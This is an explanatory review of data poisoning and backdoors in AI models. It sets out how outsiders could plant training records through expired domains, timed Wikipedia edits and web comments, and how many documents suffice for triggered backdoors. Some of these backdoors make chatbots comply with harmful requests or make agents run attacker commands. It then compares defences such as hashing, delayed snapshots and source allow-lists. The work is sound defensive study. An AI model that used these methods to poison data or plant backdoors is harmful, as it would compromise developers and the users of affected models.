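# Preventing and Repairing Poisoned AI Models: Training Data Provenance Controls Compared with Unlearning, Fine-Tuning and Pruning

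## How training data is poisoned and where a defender can act

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. A chatbot or an image classifier gets its behaviour from examples, usually far more than any person could read, and someone who can slip their own examples into the collection can influence what the model does after training. A *poisoned record* is a training document, image or other example that someone has planted or altered for that purpose. A developer can try to keep such records out of the training set or to remove their effect from the finished model. Which of these a developer can do depends on where the data came from, who has a copy of it, and who holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

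Data poisoning is older than language models. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first known attack to 2006, against a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, applied the idea to neural networks in the form that most later research has studied. They trained a classifier of US street signs that read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. This is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned records and shows only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. By 2018 researchers had published both screens for poisoned training data and repairs for poisoned networks (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). Later work turned to the web, where Nicholas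 Carlini and others showed that an outsider could change pages that large public datasets draw on. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch to test whether such changes would still affect the finished chatbot, and found that they did for three of the four attacks they tried.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. The real incidents NIST lists, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from new submissions after release.

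### From web page to working model

A language model passes through a series of stages on its way to the user, and poison can enter at several of them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one such series unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models along with the final ones. (A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights.)

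The first step is a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and saves them. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Text extraction then converts each page to plain text and removes menus and other boilerplate. The third step is filtering. Simple rules remove documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. One classifier removes text in the wrong language, and another scores the remaining text for quality. Deduplication removes copies.

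*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) follows planted text through these stages and identifies who controls each. The owner of a website decides whether strangers can post on it. The crawl's operator and the developer decide what to collect and how to extract text from it, and the developer decides what the filters discard. The attacker directly controls almost none of this, so whether planted text reaches the training data is a matter of probability. Extraction alone can block a whole method of delivery. Graf and colleagues found that text in automatically placed advertisements does not reach the extracted pages, whereas most reader comments do.

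Developers then select a training set from the surviving text. The Olmo 3 team drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool of about 9 trillion, leaving out the lowest-scoring web text and repeating the highest-scoring text up to seven times. A poisoned record that scored well would presumably be repeated too, so the number of poisoned records an attacker plants can differ from the number used in training. It also helps to distinguish the *poison dose*, the number of poisoned records in the training set, from their percentage, because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

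In *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token of this text. Olmo 3 then went through two shorter rounds, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. *Post-training* turns the result into an assistant or an agent that runs commands and uses software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a reward when its answer passes a check.

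Post-training data is smaller than a web crawl and developers vet it more closely, but outsiders can still get poisoned examples into it. NIST notes that example answers and human ratings may come from many participants. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could become one of the outside contractors, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning web data.

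At release, some developers offer their model only as an online service, others publish the final weights, and a few also publish the training data. People who download a model often adapt it and publish the result. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 250 million downloads for the four most popular models on one repository, Hugging Face. It also distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies records and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. Someone who receives only the weights can rarely tell which has happened, and clean training data is no protection if a later owner altered the weights.

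### What attackers want

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to degrade a model's overall performance. Researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on junk mail padded with long runs of words from legitimate messages, which made it block legitimate mail. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to do much the same to today's chatbots. These attacks are also the easiest to notice because, as NIST observes, they lower the ordinary performance figures that developers already watch.

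An attacker may instead want the model to fail only on chosen inputs. NIST cites a case in which someone submitted many slightly different samples of a single ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal detection service would misclassify that family. The service could still classify every other file correctly. NIST calls such attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

Triggered behaviour, the aim in the stop-sign experiment, does not require the attacker to choose particular inputs in advance, because any sign with the sticker will work. The developer does not know about the sticker and so has no reason to test for it.

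The final aim is a lasting bias in a model's opinions or recommendations. Zhang and colleagues trained models on planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one brand of printer to another. This bias needs no trigger, so it can reach every user who asks about printers. It is hard to catch because a model might also have picked up a mild preference for one brand from honest reviews.

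Researchers do not classify attacks this neatly. Zhang and colleagues call one of their attacks "denial of service", which suggests general degradation, but the model produces gibberish only when the trigger is present. Graf and colleagues classify a similar attack as model degradation. Fendley and colleagues complain that even "stealthiness" has been used to mean both that poison is hard to detect and that there is little of it. For a defender, it matters more whether ordinary testing would reveal the behaviour, and by that standard the gibberish attack belongs with the backdoors.

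The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a success. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, put the resulting models through clean post-training, and tested them as agents that type commands into a computer. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters (individual weights), had an attack success rate of 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. But they gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the attacker's command at least once. They argue that a deployed agent meets many users and the attacker needs only one success. This is a reasonable justification, but it means the rates can't be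 compared with those from single tries.

Researchers use this measure alongside performance on clean inputs. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Good test scores are therefore not evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Souly and colleagues also test the model with a cue that resembles the trigger. If the backdoor doesn't activate, it is precise, and a tester is less likely to set it off by accident. None of these measures suits a bias that needs no trigger. To measure that kind of bias, Zhang and colleagues compared how probable the model found an answer favouring the planted brand and one favouring its rival.

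### Three kinds of defence

A *provenance control* checks where data or a model came from, who has handled it and whether it has changed since, without judging its content. It requires a reference that the defender has reason to trust. A common example is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher of a dataset posts the hashes, and whoever downloads the data recomputes them and compares. NIST recommends this for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, because an attacker may buy one of the listed domains and change what is there. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher fingerprinted, but it can't reveal poison that was already in the file.

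*Content screening* means removing or rewriting records because of what they contain. This includes quality filters and deduplication, even when the developer did not install them to stop an attacker. The defender needs the records and some idea of how a poisoned record differs from a clean one. The second is harder to get. According to NIST, statistical screens work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Hu and colleagues wrote most of their effective poison as ordinary technical prose, without the chat formatting that a filter might look for.

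NIST also reports a theoretical result that, without some further assumption about the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If most photographs of cows include grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, in the same way that it would learn a planted sticker. Any screen for poisoned records therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker. Its *recall*, the share of poisoned records it catches, applies only to the attacks on which it was measured. Even a high recall can be too low, since a screen that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned records misses 250.

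*Repair* is any change to an already trained model meant to remove the effect of poisoned records. The methods include further training on clean data, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and direct edits to the weights. Li and colleagues find that defences applied after training typically assume full access to the model and a small set of clean examples. *Unlearning* is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular records, usually without full retraining, so a defender must first identify those records. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records requires the most of a defender, who needs the whole dataset, a list of what to leave out, and the money to train again. Many repairs also rely on assumptions about the trigger. NIST warns that researchers designed most of them for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and that newer triggers,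 which may vary with the input or depend on its meaning, break that assumption.

Li and colleagues describe other defences that act during training, for instance by favouring the records that seem most reliable. These defences are closely related to content screening, and only whoever runs the training can use them.

### Who can use which

A defender's options depend mainly on what they have access to. This differs between a laboratory that pretrains on the web, a company that fine-tunes on a dataset it obtained from others, and a user who downloads a finished checkpoint without seeing its training data.

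| Defender | Provenance control | Content screening | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that pretrains on the web | Workable for fixed files and known suppliers, weak for open web pages | All training data | Every kind, including full retraining |
| Company that fine-tunes on an outside dataset | The dataset and the base model | The fine-tuning dataset, but seldom the base model's data | Fine-tuning again from the base model; other methods if it holds the weights |
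| User of a downloaded checkpoint | The file and its publisher | None | Only methods that do without the original records |

In principle, the laboratory training a model can use every defence. In practice, a web crawl is too large for anyone to vouch for everyone who wrote its pages, and finding poison late is expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues value at \$2.75 million. Pretraining and the two shorter rounds after it took about 47 of those days. A laboratory that finds poison in its crawl and decides to retrain must pay most of that bill again. If the poison is in the post-training data, the laboratory can return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat about nine days' work.

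A company that fine-tunes a model can be attacked through either its dataset or the base model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The company can examine the dataset before using it, but it usually has to rely on the publisher for the safety of the base model. Many companies fine-tune through a provider's online service and never hold the weights, so they cannot prune or edit them, but they can still clean the dataset and fine-tune again.

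In 2017, Gu and colleagues described a user who finds a model in an online repository, measures its accuracy on held-out examples, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Their backdoored sign classifier would have passed this check, because it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. A fully open release like Olmo 3 helps somewhat because users can examine the training data, but few could search trillions of tokens, and most open-weight models come without their data. In such cases, NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and building the surrounding application so that a bad output can do little harm.

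## How much poison an outsider can get into a web corpus, and how much is enough

A laboratory that pretrains on the web can estimate its exposure by working out how many poisoned records an outsider could get into the corpus and how many it takes to change the model. For years researchers worked on the second question and assumed that an attacker could already edit the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted this assumption across a very large literature. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they examined whether it was true and found two ways to poison datasets then in wide use.

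### Expired domains and timed edits

The first way works against datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two large collections for training image models, contain only image addresses and captions. Users have to download the images themselves, perhaps years after the compilers did. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the downloader see different things at the same address.

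An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for \$60 a year by buying the expired domains that hosted the most images per dollar. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Its compilers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains recorded early on had expired before the release.

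An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, so they can only replace images whose existing captions suit the attack. To test whether that was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests that arrived, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

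The second way, which they call frontrunning, works against Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches the page. In 2022 the process went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could guess to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of the edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

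They made no edits themselves, and they concede that rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing on that scale. The 6.5% is easier to use as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. This estimate may understate what an attacker could do, because it allows only one try per article.

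Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes of their images. COYO-700M has only a looser fingerprint, which an attacker can get around. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) have no hashes.

Wikipedia's case is less clear. The foundation that runs the site acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 it cut its snapshots from two a month to one and introduced a new export system, according to an entry in its public work tracker, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). It says it made the change because the new files are more stable, and it does not mention poisoning. According to another entry, the new exports draw on a table of current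 page versions that is updated daily, so the article-by-article timetable of 2022 probably doesn't describe them. However, the foundation had no plans to withdraw the older system's file of current articles, which is an obvious one to train on. The 6.5% estimate therefore applies to 2022, and someone would have to repeat the measurement to know today's figure.

### Comments on other people's pages

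Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant text in ordinary web pages and chose public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by measuring three stages and multiplying the results.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, and ran the copies through the open tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Simple rules passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Overall,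 5.5% of the pages that remained after text extraction passed all the filters.

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

A page picked at random from the crawl therefore has about a 0.13% chance of being included. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured stages support the lower number.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this well within the reach of automated posting.

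The first of the three numbers is the weakest, because a page that has comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by publishing platform, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises above 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would reduce the chance further. The researchers tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves with default settings, because posting on real sites could have harmed the people who run and read them.

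Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had passed the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole pages, and one short comment has little effect on the result. For the same reason, a filter not designed to detect poison won't catch a fluent planted comment.

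Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of documents is a larger share than all of Wikipedia contributes. The comparison slightly overstates what an attacker could do, because reaching that share would require posting on every page in the crawl that allows it. The estimate also comes from a single open pipeline, and companies that run their own crawlers and filters may let in more or less poison.

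Anyone can pay to advertise on thousands of other people's pages, but the text of those advertisements doesn't reach the corpus. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that did run the scripts. Three-quarters of the slots now held frames from other sites, whose contents the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. The little text it could read came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, not from advertisers.

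### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their domain-buying attack. In CC3M, an older image dataset for which they had the original pictures, they searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found no malicious case among the few thousand domains they checked. But a careful attacker's changes would have been hard to spot, because images on the web constantly change for innocent reasons. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its roughly 400 million images no longer closely matched the originals.

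Neither Graf et al. nor Hu et al., both writing in the second half of 2026, cite a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a language model through its pretraining data, and NIST's list of incidents doesn't include one. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody has a reason to look for a backdoor that works as intended. For now, estimates of the danger have to come from experiments.

### How many documents are enough

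In the largest such experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio an influential earlier study recommended for making the most of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times. They used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues' work.

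The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at each size, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

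Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, so Souly and colleagues also tested another. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The main exception was when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The attack then needed more examples, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates. This wouldn't help a defender much, since a few hundred documents scattered across a web corpus would seldom share a batch.

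The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

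$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it's better not to extend this one far beyond the range they tested.

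They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's online service to switch languages when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so the number needed was "near-constant" with respect to the amount of clean data. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. At the highest setting 20 poisoned examples were enough, and at the lowest it took 90.

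Backdoors also fade under further clean training. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started close to 100% in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In another test, they added five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's original schedule and finished the schedule on clean text. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took longer than the last. A developer can't count on the rest of pretraining to remove a backdoor. Post-training teaches the model different things, so its effect needs separate tests.

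### Why counts and percentages disagree

Earlier studies of pretraining usually measured poison as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. By that measure, large models look safer than small ones because they train on more text, so an attacker has to plant more poison. For documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% of the training text is about 7,000 documents for a 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 for a 13-billion-parameter model. If 250 documents are enough for both, the larger model looks less safe, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to plant them, since a bigger corpus takes in more of the web.

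The extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison, perhaps partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues suggest. Another likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn any other response to it.

This second reason wouldn't apply to every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is about the decline in a model's general quality as the share of poison rises. A percentage is a sensible measure there, since good and bad documents pull the same predictions in different directions. For a bias towards a brand, it is less clear whether a percentage or a count is the better measure, because the clean text may discuss the brand too. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of bias in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.001% of pretraining tokens favoured one of two rival companies,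 the smallest model's preference for it rose by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. But the largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, so it had seen 20 times as many planted tokens, perhaps 10,000 short comments compared with 500. The result fits the view that counts matter, but larger models could also pick up the bias more easily. At 0.1%, both models shifted by about 19 points, which looks like a ceiling.

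It is also unclear how far the constant extends. Developers now train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. In Olmo 3's mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000007% of the text, less than a twentieth of their share in the 13-billion-parameter test. The experiments did not test poison that diluted, though the trend gives no reason to expect a sudden cut-off.

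### Other backdoors need other doses

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues' pretraining result concerned gibberish in models much smaller than the leading ones, and doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, though people often quote 250 documents as enough for any backdoor.

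Hu and colleagues have since provided some evidence that they do. After clean post-training, the attack success rate of their command backdoor was 0% with 250 poisoned documents in every model they tried, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents it was at most 1.4%, and with 50,000 it ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. Their 92.7% rate took about half a million documents, going by their document counts. All these rates again allow 32 tries at each prompt.

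This result is not directly comparable with the gibberish result, because Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models without any post-training. The higher dose could reflect a behaviour that is harder to implant, post-training that removed some of the poison's effect, or both. The results also don't support the idea that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for this behaviour regardless of corpus size. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% in one with 4 billion, whose corpus was two and a half times as large. But each of those figures comes from a single run, and three runs of the larger model at the full dose, differing only in random seed, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. It would take many more runs to tell whether a larger corpus dilutes the poison's effect.

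Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, and adding clean data did not prevent it. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold is more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. By contrast, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% from 90 poisoned samples, using a trigger based on the length of the input.

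The table applies Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate of 0.13% to the doses tested in pretraining, to address the earlier question of access.

| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Result in experiments | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish backdoor at every size up to 13 billion parameters; command backdoor at 0% | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| 2,500 | Command backdoor at 1.4% or less | 1.9 million | 65,000 |
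| 50,000 | Command backdoor at 0.6% to 20.8% | 38 million | 1.3 million |
| About 500,000 | Command backdoor at up to 92.7% | 380 million | 13 million |

One patient person with a posting script could manage the first row. The last row would take a very large spam campaign, which website owners and anti-spam services would have a good chance of noticing. An attacker who owns websites can also fill whole pages with poison, as well as posting comments.

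The table probably also overstates the attacker's reach, because it treats a planted comment as equal to a poisoned document, which no experiment has shown. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' about 200, whereas a planted comment of 38 words is about 50 tokens in the middle of a page about something else. Deduplication and rewriting of the crawl could also remove some of the comments. A laboratory can replace the inclusion rate with its own by running Graf and colleagues' published code on its own crawl and filters. It is harder to determine how many poisoned documents are enough. For a simple backdoor, 250 is a reasonable planning figure, but for a behaviour that nobody has tested, a laboratory has no measured threshold below which it could call its corpus safe.

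## Controlling where data and models come from

Nobody knows how many poisoned records are too many when a behaviour hasn't been tested, so a developer has reason to keep out as many as possible. Provenance controls can help even if the developer doesn't know what poisoned data looks like, but they require a trustworthy reference, such as an earlier copy of the file or a supplier who will vouch for it. A company buying a dataset can usually get at least one of these, but neither exists for most of the open web.

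Governments now recommend these controls in some detail. The longest official account is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other American agencies and the cyber-security authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) is the New Zealand edition of Australian guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the guidance revises and expands an older publication of the same name, not the NSA document.

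### Checking that files have not changed

The simplest remedy for the domain-buying attack on image datasets would be to publish the images themselves as one fixed collection, not just their addresses. Carlini and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most large datasets because of the cost, privacy and legal problems, and propose publishing a hash of every image instead. The maintainer downloads image $x_i$ when adding it to the index, computes its hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ with a standard function such as SHA-256, and lists the hash beside the address and caption. Anyone who later downloads an image $x'_i$ from that address computes the hash again and keeps the image only if

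$$H(x'_i) = h_i$$

A new owner of the domain can serve any picture, but the download tool will discard it. Carlini and colleagues call this perfect protection against the attack.

However, the hash changes whenever the file does, even if the change is harmless. A website may recompress its images, crop them or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. When they downloaded from the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting every mismatch would have discarded the other 1.8 million and left a third of the dataset. The researchers had searched CC3M for hijacked domains and found no malicious case, so very few of the discarded images were likely to be poisoned.

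A developer who downloads promptly should lose less than one who downloads after five years. The loss could still be large, because many of LAION-400M's images had changed within months of its release.

A perceptual hash gives the same or nearly the same fingerprint to two files that look alike, so it would keep many of the resized and recompressed images. But other researchers have shown how to alter a picture to evade such a hash, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attacker could get poisoned images past one.

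The NSA recommends exact hashes and tells downloaders to discard any file that doesn't match. It also tells the dataset's curators to download the listed files again from time to time and remove or review any that have changed. This could recover some of the discarded data, since a curator who accepts a resized picture could publish a new hash for it. But someone then has to judge the changed pictures by their content, which the hash was supposed to make unnecessary.

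A published hash is also useless if nobody checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of face photographs, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. PubFig's users had to run a separate program to do it. Newer datasets are easier to protect because most people download them with the same tool, img2dataset, which made 75% of the requests that reached the researchers' own domains. The researchers added hash checking to img2dataset, but it only protects users who turn it on.

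The same mistake appeared in AI coding agents in 2026. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed that September in four agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Marketplaces used a hash to pin each plugin to one reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it.

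Even if everyone checks a file's hash, it can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the hash was computed. NCSC-NZ notes the same limit for checksums and signatures. If a Wikipedia snapshot captures a malicious edit, the hash will still match for everyone who downloads it. Similarly, the hashes that LAION-400M's maintainers added after the dataset's release can't expose an earlier substitution unless the maintainers had kept the original files.

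Finally, the check assumes that the index's maintainer is honest. Anyone who controlled the index could rewrite its captions, or send a chosen victim a different version from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that expose fraudulent website certificates. A victim could then see that their copy differed from the public one. Outsiders could also search the log for bad captions and expired domains, but someone would have to do this work.

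### Delaying and shuffling snapshots

Hashes can't stop the timed edits to Wikipedia, because there is no fixed copy before the snapshot to check it against. The defence is to increase how long a bad edit must survive to be included in the snapshot, and Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The first is to process the articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who doesn't know when the process will reach an article can't edit it just beforehand, so the edit has to stay up until the process happens to arrive. On English Wikipedia, volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a malicious edit would be

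$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit each time a volunteer removes it.

The second is to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues exclude other editors' changes because an attacker could use the wait to undo good edits. From records of past vandalism, they estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, reducing the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five.

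Either defence would therefore leave a bad edit with about a one-in-ten chance of getting in. That is higher than the 6.5% that the same researchers estimated for Wikipedia with no defence, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate. They couldn't tell exactly when the 2022 snapshot had reached each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it would have worked at both ends of the range of possible times. The figures for the defences are averages and don't include this caution. The true success rate without a defence was probably a good deal higher than 6.5%, so the fivefold reduction is a better guide to what a hold would achieve. Even with a hold, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles could get them with about 2,500 edits (250 / 0.10), if rate limits and bans allowed that many.

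These estimates also cover only edits that volunteers eventually reverted. A subtle change that looks fine to a moderator may never be removed, and review is slower for articles with few readers and in languages with few moderators. The NSA recommends both defences to organisations that publish snapshots, with much the same caveats. It also advises users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but it doesn't name anyone who does this for Wikipedia.

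### Choosing sources

Neither hashing nor delay works for a general web crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare a page with, no curator watches for bad edits, and a legitimate page may change completely between visits. Developers therefore have to decide which pages to trust.

The strictest policy is an allow-list, under which the developer takes text only from approved sources. For pretraining, this would greatly reduce the available data. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open corpora. A developer that excluded Common Crawl would lose nearly all its documents, although the share of text lost could be smaller if documents from other sources are longer. Developers of large models would find this loss hard to accept because they need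 so much text. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power spent on training it. Olmo 3's entire pool, including web pages, has only about 9 trillion.

A developer could instead allow only selected websites within the crawl, but someone would have to decide which ones to trust. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best", and the NSA considers such judgements insufficient. Trusting whole domains is part of the problem, because a newspaper's articles may be reliable while the comments beneath them come from anyone, and a respectable domain can lapse and pass to a new owner.

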